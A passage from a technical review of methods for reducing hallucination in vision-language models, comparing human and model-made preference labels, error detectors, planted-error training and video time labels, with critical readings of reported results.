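All figures are percentages. Zhang and colleagues call the improvements in hallucination notable, but with the usual 300 images, the CHAIR-s results amount to five, one and seven fewer flawed descriptions. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. They also searched over several learning rates and loss weights for the best settings, which tends to make small gains look larger. Most of the changes are in the same direction, so there may be a slight real effect.

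The largest of these models named a false object in 44% of its descriptions, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the result. That rate is not far below Muffin's 50.5%, although the two evaluations may differ in detail.

The same training improved other qualities a good deal. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the detailed-description score on LLaVA-Bench rose from 91.8 to 104.0. Its average MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but its hallucination rate on that benchmark stayed the same. This can happen because the rate depends only on whether each response scores at least 3. An accurate answer that becomes more informative might go from 3 to 5, which raises the average without removing a hallucination.

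MM-RLHF's raters judged helpfulness and ethics as well as accuracy, so its preference pairs weren't designed only to reduce false claims. Training on accurate human preferences can produce a model that people like more but that hallucinates about as often as before.

### When the model would not have written the correction

The raters' standards may explain the weak result, but so may the source of the responses. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on answers from much larger ones. Yang and colleagues argue that the source of the responses matters more than most researchers had recognised, because DPO learns poorly from responses the model being trained would almost never write itself.

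They call a response on-policy if the frozen copy of the model gives it more than some small probability, and off-policy otherwise. A human correction can be off-policy even when it changes text that the model wrote, because the model may give the corrected words a very low probability.

#### The argument

Yang and colleagues base part of their argument on the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the frozen copy. If the frozen copy gives a response zero probability, the KL divergence becomes infinite when the model gives that response any probability. They conclude that a response with near-zero probability can never be learned.

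This is too strong for real models. A language model gives every token some probability, so the penalty stays finite. Long responses also have tiny probabilities even when the model wrote them. For example, if each of 60 tokens had a probability of 60%, the whole response would have a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion.

The other part concerns how long DPO keeps learning from a pair. The strength of an update is proportional to

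$$\sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right),$$

which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a chosen response whose log-probability rises from −120 to −80, while the rejected response stays where it was. The gap is $0.1 \times 40 = 4$, and the strength falls from 0.5 to $\sigma(-4) = 0.018$. Training on this pair has almost stopped, yet the model is still extremely unlikely to write the corrected response.

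This explanation is more convincing, but it applies mainly to long rewrites. If the only change is from "red" to "blue", and the model raises the probability of "blue" from 1% to 50%, the log-ratio is 3.9. With the same $\beta$, the strength falls only to about 0.4, so the model would learn the new word well before the updates faded.

#### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested their argument with 4,800 examples. GPT-4V, rather than human raters, corrected responses from LLaVA-1.5 with as few changes as possible. Their proposed fix is ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected responses and on reference answers before DPO, so that the model is more likely to write such text. The fine-tuned model then becomes the frozen copy for DPO.

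The researchers measured the average log-probability of tokens in 200 heavily revised responses. DPO alone hardly changed it, but DPO with the extra step clearly raised it. On these responses, DPO alone also barely moved the smaller model from the original, with an average KL divergence of 0.039, compared with 0.371 after both stages.

The AMBER results show what each stage did to the descriptions.

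| Training | 7B: responses with a false object | 7B: coverage | 13B: responses with a false object | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| DPO without the extra step | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Extra fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| Extra fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

DPO without the extra step still reduced the smaller model's hallucination rate by 35%, so off-policy corrections were useful. The larger model's rate fell by only 14%, which fits the argument better. For both models, adding the extra step roughly halved the rate that DPO reached alone.

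The comparison doesn't prove that being on-policy caused the difference. The extra step also gives the model two more passes over accurate text, and that text alone reduced errors by about a third in both models. Separating the two explanations would require a control group that gets the same amount of extra training without becoming more likely to produce the corrections.

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced errors while coverage rose slightly, so the improvement at that stage didn't come simply from naming fewer objects. DPO then brought another large drop in errors, but coverage fell by about five points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the final models are slightly conservative and likely to omit ambiguous details.

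The POPE results also show more cautious answers, with fewer invented objects but more missed ones. For the smaller model, precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. If half of the 3,000 questions concern objects that are present, these percentages mean that false "yes" answers fell by 99, from 146 to 47, while false "no" answers rose by 169, from 306 to 475.

#### How the argument fits the human-labelled sets

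Results from the four sets give the on-policy argument some support. RLHF-V's corrections had a large effect on Muffin, whose text they corrected, and a small one on LLaVA. MM-RLHF's labels, which were for answers by other models, hardly changed hallucination. But the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons did not raise the MMHal-Bench score by themselves, even though the responses came from the model in training. The sets also differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

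However, Zhang and colleagues also found that training LLaVA-OneVision on pairs of its own responses (on-policy data) helped much less across the benchmarks than training it on human-ranked answers from larger models. They had the small model write eight responses to each question and ranked them with reward models. On difficult questions, all eight were sometimes wrong, so there was no correct response to choose. The human labels were probably also more accurate, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole difference.

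A direct test could keep the raters and the task fixed. People would correct one model's responses, and researchers would measure the probability the model assigned to each correction. They could then train one copy of the model on the more probable corrections and another on the less probable ones, matching the two groups for type of error and number of words changed. People would mark false claims and omissions in both copies' new descriptions.

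## Using models to make or check the labels

A quick human ranking of a picture can cost 30 cents, while longer judgements take a trained rater several minutes. Model judges are far cheaper, but researchers disagree about how much a project loses by using them.

Zhang and colleagues paid more than 50 people to rate responses for *MM-RLHF* because good responses often differ only in small visual details, which the models of early 2025 missed. A model judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it judges. If both encode a painted fibreglass hull in a way that suggests wood, the judge will approve "wooden boat", and training on that label will make the error more likely. People are less likely to make the same mistakes as the model, and they can report that a question has no answer.

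Human raters disagree on at least a quarter of comparisons of answers about images and miss many subtle errors, so a model can match them without being perfect. Preference training uses thousands of pairs, so it can tolerate some wrong labels if the mistakes don't all favour the same kind of answer. If a program inserts the errors into answers, nobody has to find them, because the program records what it changed.

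### A model ranks the responses

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, collected 82,400 instructions about 67,000 images. For each instruction, they drew at least four models at random from a pool of 12 and had each write a response. In a single request, they gave GPT-4V the image, the instruction, four responses and written criteria. GPT-4V scored each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and gave a rationale for each score. They then paired the responses to each instruction, marked the one with the higher average score as preferred, and discarded ties. This produced 399,400 preference pairs.

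Faithfulness makes up only a third of that average. A response that scores 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, so it ranks above a more faithful one that scores 3, 4 and 5 and averages 4. Some of the chosen responses are therefore probably less accurate than the rejected ones, even where GPT-4V judged the picture correctly.

Labelling cost $0.004 per instruction, or about $330 for the whole set. The paper's text gives this as roughly 1/45 of the cost of human labels, but its table of datasets lists 50 cents per sample for LLaVA-RLHF, which would make the ratio 1/125.

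On 200 randomly drawn comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with human verdicts 76% of the time (plus or minus about six points), the same rate at which people agreed with each other. The volunteers compared overall quality, so this figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4V noticed a false claim, and Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may favour long but inaccurate responses. GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models in the pool. It gave its own responses an average of 4.60 for faithfulness, while no other model averaged more than 3.58. GPT-4V was probably the best model in the pool, but scores from another developer's model would have been more convincing.

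Training Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs with DPO produced a model called Silkie. Its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.89 to 3.02 while its average answer grew from 22 to 27 words, so shorter answers don't explain the gain. The model also seems to have learned more than a preference for longer answers. Training with the GPT-4V labels raised the perception score on MME, a test of general visual skills, from 1,439 to 1,540, while training with the longest response always labelled as chosen lowered it to 1,334.

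#### The comparison with RLHF-V

Li, Xie and colleagues also compared their labels with human ones. They trained one model on RLHF-V's 1,400 human corrections and another on 1,400 randomly drawn VLFeedback prompts. For each VLFeedback prompt, they paired the highest-ranked response with the lowest-ranked.

The human corrections reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered the scores on MM-Vet and the reasoning part of MME. The model-made labels improved the scores on MM-Vet and the perception part of MME but barely changed the MMHal-Bench score. The paper concludes that AI labels bring more comprehensive improvements than human ones. That is a fair conclusion from the general tests, but the human labels reduced hallucination more.

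The test compares human and model labellers, but it also compares two forms of label. The responses in an RLHF-V pair differ only where a person corrected something, while those in a VLFeedback pair were written separately and differ greatly in quality. A model could also have written corrections like the ones in RLHF-V.

Comparing equal numbers of human and model labels also doesn't reflect how people would use them. At VLFeedback's price, labelling 1,400 instructions costs less than $6. In a separate experiment, performance barely changed until training used about a fifth of VLFeedback, or 16,500 instructions, and then kept improving up to the full set. At equal cost, the model-labelled set would be much larger, but nobody seems to have run that comparison for hallucination.

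### A detector finds the errors and a rewriter removes them

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, had models produce corrections instead of rankings. Their method, HSA-DPO, has five steps:

1. The model to be trained describes images and answers reasoning questions about them.
2. GPT-4 or GPT-4V goes through a small set of these responses sentence by sentence. For each error, it records the type, the reason and a severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (a fabrication that changes the scene).
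3. The researchers train an open model on these records, so that it can detect errors on its own.
4. The detector marks the errors in new responses, and LLaVA-1.5 rewrites each response using the marks.
5. The rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

People are still involved, but only indirectly. To give feedback on image descriptions, GPT-4 used notes about parts of each image, which human annotators had written for Visual Genome, a public image collection. Its feedback was more accurate with these notes than with the images alone.

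The severity scores enter the DPO loss as a weight on the rejected response's log-ratio. The weight is the average severity over the response's $T$ sentences:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the severity of sentence $j$, or 0 if it has no error. One invented person in a four-sentence response gives $S = 3/4$, and the same invention in a ten-sentence response gives 0.3. At the start of training, the pressure against the rejected response is proportional to $S$, so the error counts for less in the longer description. In both cases the pressure is weaker than in ordinary DPO, where the weight is 1.

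Xiao and colleagues tested the parts separately on LLaVA-1.5.

| Training | CHAIR-s, Object HalBench | Coverage, AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1% | 52.1% |
| Whole-response preferences from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 53.6% |
| Detector and rewriter, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 47.8% |
| Detector and rewriter, severity weights | 5.3% | 47.3% |

The detector made by far the largest difference. Without its marks, LLaVA's rewrites were nearly useless as training data, so a model that can remove an error when told about it may still be unable to find it. The severity weights changed the result for about four descriptions, assuming the test used the usual 300 images. The whole-response preferences left more errors but increased coverage, which some users would prefer.

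The abstract reports reductions in hallucination of 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER, but the results table gives 89% and 63% for LLaVA-1.5. On MMHal-Bench, which covers more than invented objects, 48% of the trained model's responses still contained a hallucination.

#### What the $600 is compared with

| Labeller | Time per pair | Cost of 16,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 20 seconds | $4,800 |
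| GPT-4V | 8 seconds | $1,600 |
| Detector and rewriter | 5 seconds, plus 5.7 hours of training | $600 |

The pipeline costs 12.5% of the human figure. But $4,800 is 30 cents a pair, which is what Sun and colleagues reported paying for a ranking. Finding and rewriting every error in a long description takes more than 20 seconds.

The ratio therefore depends mainly on how carefully people would have looked. At the €15 an hour that SHEEP's raters earned, 16,000 labels would cost about €1,300 at 20 seconds each and €24,000 at six minutes each. The pipeline costs less than either, but it saves much more compared with careful human work than with quick rankings, and the difference in quality is probably larger too.

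#### How far to trust the detector

On a test set that Xiao and colleagues labelled by hand, the detector caught 88.8% of the false segments, and 87.8% of the segments it flagged were false. About 54% of all the segments were false, judging by the scores of another model that flagged every segment. This implies that the detector wrongly flagged around 14% of the true segments.

That false-alarm rate is tolerable when half of the text is wrong. But only 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences are false, so at the same rates only about 30% of the flags would be correct. A rewriter that acted on the flags would mostly change true sentences, and training on the resulting pairs would teach a model to avoid accurate details.

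### Rechecking 8,386 pairs

In November 2026, *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad) used newer models to check the 8,386 preference pairs released with HSA-DPO. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini each received the image, both responses and the original error notes. They had to approve a pair if the chosen response was clearly better grounded, kept the essential correct content and added no important new error. A pair failed only if both models rejected it.

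| | Prompt with rules only | Rules and two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs both judges refused | 568 (6.8%) | 1,254 (15.0%) |
| Repairs attempted | 473 | 1,063 |
| Repairs a third judge approved | 244 | 746 |
| Pairs used for training | 8,062 | 7,874 |

Adding two short text examples to the prompt more than doubled the refusals for the same pairs and judges, so neither count reliably estimates how many pairs are bad. No person audited the verdicts, and the code requested low image detail from the OpenAI judge, which would make small errors harder to spot. The error notes in the prompt also showed the judges what to look for, so the check was better suited to confirming known errors than to finding new ones.

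Alqahtani and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on the original and the rechecked pairs.

| Training data and loss | CHAIR-s | Coverage, AMBER | POPE F1, hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 51.7% | 84.2 |
| Original pairs, ordinary DPO | 37.7% | 49.9% | 83.9 |
| Original pairs, HSA-DPO | 38.0% | 50.0% | 83.9 |
| Rechecked, rules only | 36.0% | 49.6% | 83.9 |
| Rechecked, with examples | 40.3% | 50.4% | no valid result |

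F1 combines precision with the share of present objects that the model confirms. All four trained versions hallucinated less in descriptions but mentioned slightly less of what was in the images. The three with valid POPE results did no better than the original model on yes/no questions. The recheck made little difference. If the test used 300 images, training on one rechecked set led to five fewer flawed descriptions than training on the original pairs with ordinary DPO, and training on the other led to eight more.

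The rechecked versions also used a different loss, which requires a wider gap between the two responses when the rejected one contains severe errors. With the paper's settings, this changes the number inside $\sigma$ by at most 0.05 and raises the starting loss from 0.693 to at most 0.718, so it probably had little effect.

The two HSA-DPO studies also got very different results. Xiao and colleagues report that training on 8,000 pairs brought CHAIR-s below GPT-4V's 13.6%, while the direct HSA-DPO run in *Beyond Seeing* used about as many pairs and still had a CHAIR-s of 38.0%. Differences in model size, training length or test settings could explain the gap, but it is much larger than any effect of the recheck.

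### A program plants the errors

A detector can miss errors or report errors that aren't there. Planting errors in an existing text to make it worse avoids this problem. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with APASI, a method that needs no human labels and no second model.

The model being trained first describes an image, and this description becomes the chosen response. A program lists the objects in all the descriptions and counts how often each pair occurs together. It then selects about a fifth of the sentences in a description to replace, favouring later ones, where the researchers expect most hallucinations. For each, it picks an object that often occurs with those in the description but isn't mentioned there, and begins a new sentence, such as "There is a refrigerator". The model completes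 this sentence without the image, so the details come from its language patterns alone. The altered description becomes the rejected response.

Nobody checks the chosen response, so it may contain errors of its own. The method assumes only that the altered version is worse, but even that can be wrong. The program checks whether the description mentions the refrigerator, but not whether the picture shows one. If the picture shows a refrigerator that the model left out, the "planted error" may be true, and training will discourage the model from mentioning it. This problem is most likely with objects that usually occur together.

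| Version of APASI on LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR-s |
|---|---|
| Before training | 51.0% |
| Standard version, 23,000 images | 38.1% |
| Larger set, 130,000 images | 23.2% |
| Random object instead of a likely one | 44.4% |
| Only the object word replaced | 49.6% |
| Sentence written without naming an object to start from | 66.7% |

The last three rows show that planted errors have to resemble real ones. Swapping a single word often produced an absurd sentence that taught the model little. When the model wasn't given a named object to start from, it didn't reliably write false sentences, and training on those pairs made it worse.

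Standard POPE scores fell from 85.9 to 85.6, and to 85.0 with the larger set. Lu and colleagues don't report coverage in their AMBER results, so part of the large drop in CHAIR-s could come from the model naming fewer objects.

Planting an error also leaves a record of where it is and what it replaced. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EmoGavel*, used these records to train a judge of emotion descriptions for video clips. It scored 73 out of 100 for locating and repairing planted errors, compared with 45 for a judge trained only to choose the better description. On ordinary human preferences, it scored one point higher. The test errors came from the same four templates as the training errors, so the gain on planted errors may not carry over to mistakes that models make on their own.

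### A reward model without human preference labels

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, used planted errors to train a reward model. A program changed a colour, number, size or position word in existing image captions, such as "red fence" to "blue fence". In other captions, it reordered the sentences, substituted the ending of another caption or replaced the whole text. The editing uses no model, and building 22,000 pairs takes ten seconds on one processor core. The method avoids the work of comparing responses, but it still depends on captions written by people.

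The reward model is tiny. A frozen copy of Qwen3-VL processes the image and the response, and a middle layer supplies a vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ for each token $t$ of the response $y$. The score is

$$r(I,x,y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y}\mathbf{h}_t.$$

Training uses the pairwise loss to adjust only $\mathbf{w}$, which has 2,048 numbers in the smallest version. On VL-RewardBench, the largest version scored 72.4%, against 65.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On another benchmark, asking the same Qwen model directly for a verdict worked better than using the small scorer (64.6% against 59.9%).

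#### Two versions with the same score

The researchers then trained two versions on separate quarters of the planted pairs. They divided the pairs using CLIP, an older model that scores how well a text matches an image. The edit clearly lowered the CLIP score in one quarter and hardly changed it in the other.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
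| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The two versions look equal in the first row, but they differ by 6.4 points at judging hallucination. With 749 test pairs, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The cause is less clear than the division suggests, because CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption. Many edits left its score unchanged only because they came later in the text, so the two versions may have learned from different parts of the caption as well as from different kinds of error.

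#### Planted errors and real ones

These reward models ranked an original caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. In a more important test, they had to choose the most accurate of 16 captions that a model had written for the same image. The captions they chose scored no better on CHAIR-s than the model's default caption. Recognising a damaged copy is apparently much easier than comparing 16 captions that each have their own mistakes.

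Li, Fan and colleagues therefore retrained the reward model on the captioning model's own mistakes. They labelled captions with CHAIR and answers to questions with an answer key, then paired correct outputs with incorrect ones. Using the retrained model to select from 16 captions lowered CHAIR-s by 5.1 points, from about 37% to 32%. A perfect selector would have lowered it to about 8%, so the retrained model missed most of the possible improvement. CHAIR was used both to label the captions and to measure the result, and it relies on object lists that people made for COCO. The result shows fewer captions with invented objects, but it doesn't show whether other errors fell or whether the selected captions contained less information.

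The retrained version did worse as a general judge. Its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.5% on VL-RewardBench as a whole, and from 76.9% to 68.8% on that benchmark's hallucination pairs. According to the abstract, it scored lower on every reward benchmark, although one table puts it slightly ahead on a reasoning test, 53.9% to 53.3%. A project that chose its reward model by benchmark score would have rejected the version that best reduced hallucination in its own captions.

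The researchers also trained the captioning model with DPO. Training on pairs chosen by a reward model lowered CHAIR-s from 44.6% to 39.0%. Pairs labelled with CHAIR and the answer key lowered it to 41.4%, and pairs with random labels lowered it to 41.2%. A drop of three or four points after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good, whether people or models made them. Few of the studies of human labels included a random-label control.

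### How well models find errors in 2026

The strongest evidence on detection comes from HalDec-Bench, where Saito and colleagues compared detectors with human labels on sentences that models actually wrote. Each detector scored how well every sentence matched the image, from 0 to 100. The table gives AUROC, the chance (in percent) that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which would be 50 for a detector that guessed.

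| Detector | LLaVA-NeXT's sentences | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini 3 Pro's | Average, eight writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama-4, 400 billion parameters | 80.9 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |

Detectors have improved much since GPT-4o, which supports the view that the objection in *MM-RLHF* is somewhat weaker now. But the models that write the descriptions have improved too, and their remaining errors are harder to find. Gemini 3 Pro is the best detector on average, but it performs close to chance on its own sentences. Bias toward its own output can't be the only cause, because no detector in the comparison scored above 62.2 on those sentences.

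Saito and colleagues also found that detectors tend to accept sentences from the beginning of a response, whether or not they are true. VBackChecker, the program that Guo and colleagues tested, did much worse on model-written descriptions than on simple questions about objects. Models newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may detect more mistakes, but they probably also make subtler ones.

### Dividing the work

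These results support using models to decide where people should look first, and having people give the final verdict on difficult claims. Suppose GPT-5 has written 10,000 sentences, of which 650 are false. A project uses Gemini 3 Pro as the detector and sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags 15% of the true sentences. If the scores for true and false sentences follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 75.8 means the detector catches about 48% of the false ones.

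| | False sentences | True sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 313 | 1,403 | 1,716 |
| Not flagged | 337 | 7,947 | 8,284 |

Raters who check only the flagged sentences read about a sixth of the text and can find at most half of the errors. Roughly one in every five or six sentences they read contains an error, instead of one in fifteen, which may help them stay alert. The project still has to check some unflagged sentences, and a random sample of 500 would contain about 20 false ones, enough to show that the detector misses many errors.

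For the flagged errors, a person can mark the wrong words and leave the rewriting to a model, since LLaVA's rewrites became useful once a detector had marked the errors. Someone then has to compare the rewrite with the picture. *Beyond Seeing* used another model for this comparison and doesn't show that this helped. If a project uses a model judge, it makes sense for the judge and the model that wrote the text to come from different developers.

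Planted errors are most useful for testing raters and reward models, where a known answer matters more than a realistic mixture of mistakes. They work better as training data when they resemble the model's own mistakes, as APASI's do. The project team should also check a sample against the pictures to confirm that the planted statements are false.

The cheap methods also rely on existing human work, including Visual Genome's region notes, the written captions and COCO's object lists. A project with medical scans or factory photographs may have nothing comparable. The first human labels are most valuable in such projects, because the team can use them both to train a detector and to measure how often it is wrong.

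## Labelling and training for video

The evidence for a claim about a photograph is a region of the image, but a claim about a video also needs a time, and some claims need several times or the whole recording. Labelling video therefore takes more work than labelling images, and researchers have so far trained models on far fewer human labels for video than for images.

### What time adds to a claim

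These invented claims concern a short video of a woman in a kitchen.

| Claim | What supports it | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| She fills the kettle | one moment that shows it | a search of the whole video |
| She fills the kettle before taking out the mugs | both events, in that order | both events, in the other order |
| She stirs the soup for a minute | the start and the end of the stirring | the same two times |
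| The cat crosses the floor twice | every crossing | a different number of crossings |
| The cat makes her laugh | a visible link between the two | signs of another cause |
| She never opens the refrigerator | a search of the whole video | one moment that shows it open |

The first and last rows require different amounts of viewing, because a rater can confirm that something happened by finding it once but has to watch the whole video to confirm that it never did. Claims containing words such as "only", "once" and "first" also depend on the rest of the video, so a rater who stops at the first matching scene will miss any error that shows up later.

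Researchers have added error types for events that unfold over time in a video. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) includes miscounts within a time interval, wrong actions, wrong order and wrong camera movements, such as describing a zoom out as a zoom in. *VERHallu* (2026) tests relations between events, such as whether one came before another, caused it or was part of it. Of its 967 questions, 497 concern causes. Answers about causes are probably the hardest to verify, because a video usually shows that one event followed another but not that the first caused the second.

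People make mistakes on video even when the clips are simple. *VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) describes a test built from pairs of videos that look different but have similar content. Reviewers kept only pairs in which each video showed one clear action. Nine people then checked the 9,295 automatically written questions and changed 1,045 of them. Four other people took the finished test, with two answering each question.

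| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a named action is the main one | 95.1% | 81.2% |
| Pick the main action from four options | 93.3% | 91.0% |
| Put two actions in order | 90.2% | 82.0% |
| Detect and describe a change of scene | 87.4% | 71.6% |

The score in the first row is stricter than it looks because an answer counts only if it is right for both videos in a pair. The last row combines two scores, one of which measures how similar the wording is to a reference, so it doesn't mean that people got 12.6% of the scene changes wrong. Some apparent human errors may instead be mistakes left in the answer key. Still, people put two actions in the wrong order often enough that one rater's verdict on a longer video shouldn't be final.

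### The rater and the model may see different videos

A rater can watch a whole video, but a vision-language model usually receives frames sampled from it. In the VidHalluc test, GPT-4o received 16 frames per video. If 16 frames are spread evenly over a two-minute video, they are 7.5 seconds apart, and a two-second action has about a 27% chance (2 / 7.5) of appearing in any of them.

If a woman opens a refrigerator between two of the frames the model receives, the answer "She never opens the refrigerator" is wrong about the video, although nothing in the model's input contradicts it. A rater who measures hallucination should mark the claim as false, because the user asked about the video. Training on the correction is riskier, because the model would learn to report an opening it cannot see, just as it would learn to guess if trained to give the name on a menu too blurred to read.

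The rater therefore needs to record both whether the claim is true of the video and whether the frames the model received were enough to decide it. The same problem arises with sound, for example when raters hear a doorbell but the model receives only pictures.

More frames help only if the model can use them. On the yes/no questions in VidHalluc, one model with 8 frames scored 58.5%, while a larger model with 32 frames scored 26.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frame count because the models differed, but it shows that missing frames aren't the only cause of errors.

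A test can separate the two causes by controlling what evidence the video shows. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) uses 801 two-option questions. The key evidence is clearly visible for 333 of them and hidden for 290. In the other 178, the video contradicts what most people would expect. Wrong answers in the first group suggest that the model failed to use the evidence. In the second group, a confident answer is a guess even when it is right. Human reviewers checked the labels, which include one for uncertainty.

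### A time interval as evidence

For video, the equivalent of a box around the kettle is an interval with a start and an end. IoU is the time two intervals share divided by the total time that either one covers, with time taking the place of the area used for regions.

Suppose a response places an event at 10 to 20 seconds, but it happens at 14 to 24 seconds. The two intervals share 6 seconds and together cover 14, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 6/14, or about 0.43.

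Some claims need several intervals. *TimeLens2* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) merges any overlapping intervals within each set, then applies the same formula to the two sets. If the cat crosses the floor from 10 to 15 seconds and again from 50 to 60 seconds, the true set totals 15 seconds.

| Claimed time | Shared | Covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–17 and 50–58 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 0.65 |
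| 10–15 only | 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
| 10–60 | 15 | 50 | 0.30 |

The second claim misses a crossing, and the third includes 35 seconds in which the cat doesn't cross. Both score poorly, but a rater would want to tell them apart because only the second claim leads to a wrong count.

IoU suits long events, but on short ones a small timing error lowers it a lot. If an event lasts from 10 to 12 seconds and a rater marks 11 to 13, both ends are a second off and the IoU is 0.33. The same shift on a one-minute event gives 0.97. *CineMME* (2026) avoids this in its labelling of speech by allowing one second of error at the start and end, and a fixed tolerance like this suits short events better than IoU does.

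#### A right answer from the wrong moment

Suppose a woman washes her hands at the start of a video, then later feeds the cat and washes her hands again. The question is "What does the woman do after feeding the cat?" A model that finds only the first wash gives the right answer for the wrong reason, and would give the same answer if she had left the room after feeding the cat.

An answer key alone can't show whether a model found the right moment in a video. NExT-GQA adds the time intervals of the evidence to an existing set of video questions, so researchers can require both a correct answer and a correct moment. Models that answered the questions well were weak at locating the evidence. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) also separates the two, instructing human annotators to rate the answer and its timestamp on separate four-point scales. The timestamp gets the lowest rating if it points to a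 part of the video far from the evidence.

Raters shouldn't count a response as fully grounded if its answer is correct but the time it gives is wrong. It may still be the better of two responses, so they should record grounding and preference separately instead of averaging them.

### How reliable existing time labels are

Researchers have used human-marked intervals for years to test whether models can find an event in a video. In *TimeLens* (2025), annotators rechecked three of the most widely used sets for events that never happen, events that happen more than once, unclear descriptions, duplicates and inaccurate times. In one set, Charades-STA, 20.6% of the items duplicated another description of the same video and 34.9% had inaccurate times.

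With duplicates, a model that finds one event gets credit for it several times. Some events can also be placed from their descriptions alone. Anyone can guess where "ending credits" belongs without watching the video, just as some questions about a picture can be answered without seeing it.

The annotators didn't see the old intervals, so they couldn't be influenced by them. The annotator who found an error also corrected it, and a different annotator checked the correction. If a batch had too many errors, the whole batch went back for relabelling.

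The corrections changed which models looked best. With the original Charades-STA labels, the open models Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Time-R1 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the corrected labels, Gemini's average IoU was 52.8%, against 39.3% and 36.6% for the other two. The open models may have learned patterns in the old labels from similar training data. A project that chose its model using the old scores would have picked a weaker one.

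#### Checking long videos in stages

In an hour of video, an event may last a few seconds and resemble many others. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the labelling into stages. Models do all the work, but the order of the stages would also suit human raters:

1. A program cuts the video at changes of scene into clips of 20 to 60 seconds, and a model describes each clip.
2. Another model writes a description of an event and lists every clip whose text supports it.
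3. Two models search those clips separately and return exact times, or nothing if they don't find the event.
4. The project keeps the item only if the two sets of times have an IoU above 0.9. It uses one model's times instead of averaging them.
5. A further model checks that the clip matches the description.
6. A larger model examines three seconds on either side of each boundary and adjusts it.

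This produced 93,232 items from 23,793 videos, including 12,091 with more than one interval. The staged search is sensible, but it has three weaknesses as a check.

The two models that have to agree may well share mistakes, because one is Qwen3-VL and the other is a version of Qwen3-VL with extra training on time labels. The models also search only the clips selected from the written descriptions, so the pipeline can miss a repeated event. If a description leaves out the cat's second crossing, neither model searches for it, and the two can agree on an incomplete answer.

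The strict threshold also favours long events. The models give times to the nearest second. If they differ by one second at one end of an event, the IoU exceeds 0.9 only when the longer interval lasts more than ten seconds. Shorter events therefore pass the filter only when the models agree exactly. Brief events are also the most likely to fall between sampled frames, so a project that copies this filter should have people label some of the rejected items.

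### What training on video labels has achieved

Human-labelled evidence for video is limited. Only about 14% of the questions in MM-RLHF are about videos. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the full dataset and tested them on both images and video.

| Model | Video-MME, multiple choice | VideoChatGPT, graded answers | VideoDC, graded descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, 1 billion parameters | 45.66% → 45.71% | 2.26 → 2.59 | 2.91 → 3.07 |
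| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 43.92% → 44.00% | 2.56 → 2.66 | 2.88 → 2.96 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 58.29% → 58.33% | 2.87 → 3.22 | 3.32 → 3.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, while GPT-4o's grades for written answers rose for all three models. The models may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o grades higher, without getting any better at interpreting the videos. Their descriptions could also have become more accurate in ways the multiple-choice questions don't test. The experiment can't separate the effect of the video labels from that of the much larger set of image labels.

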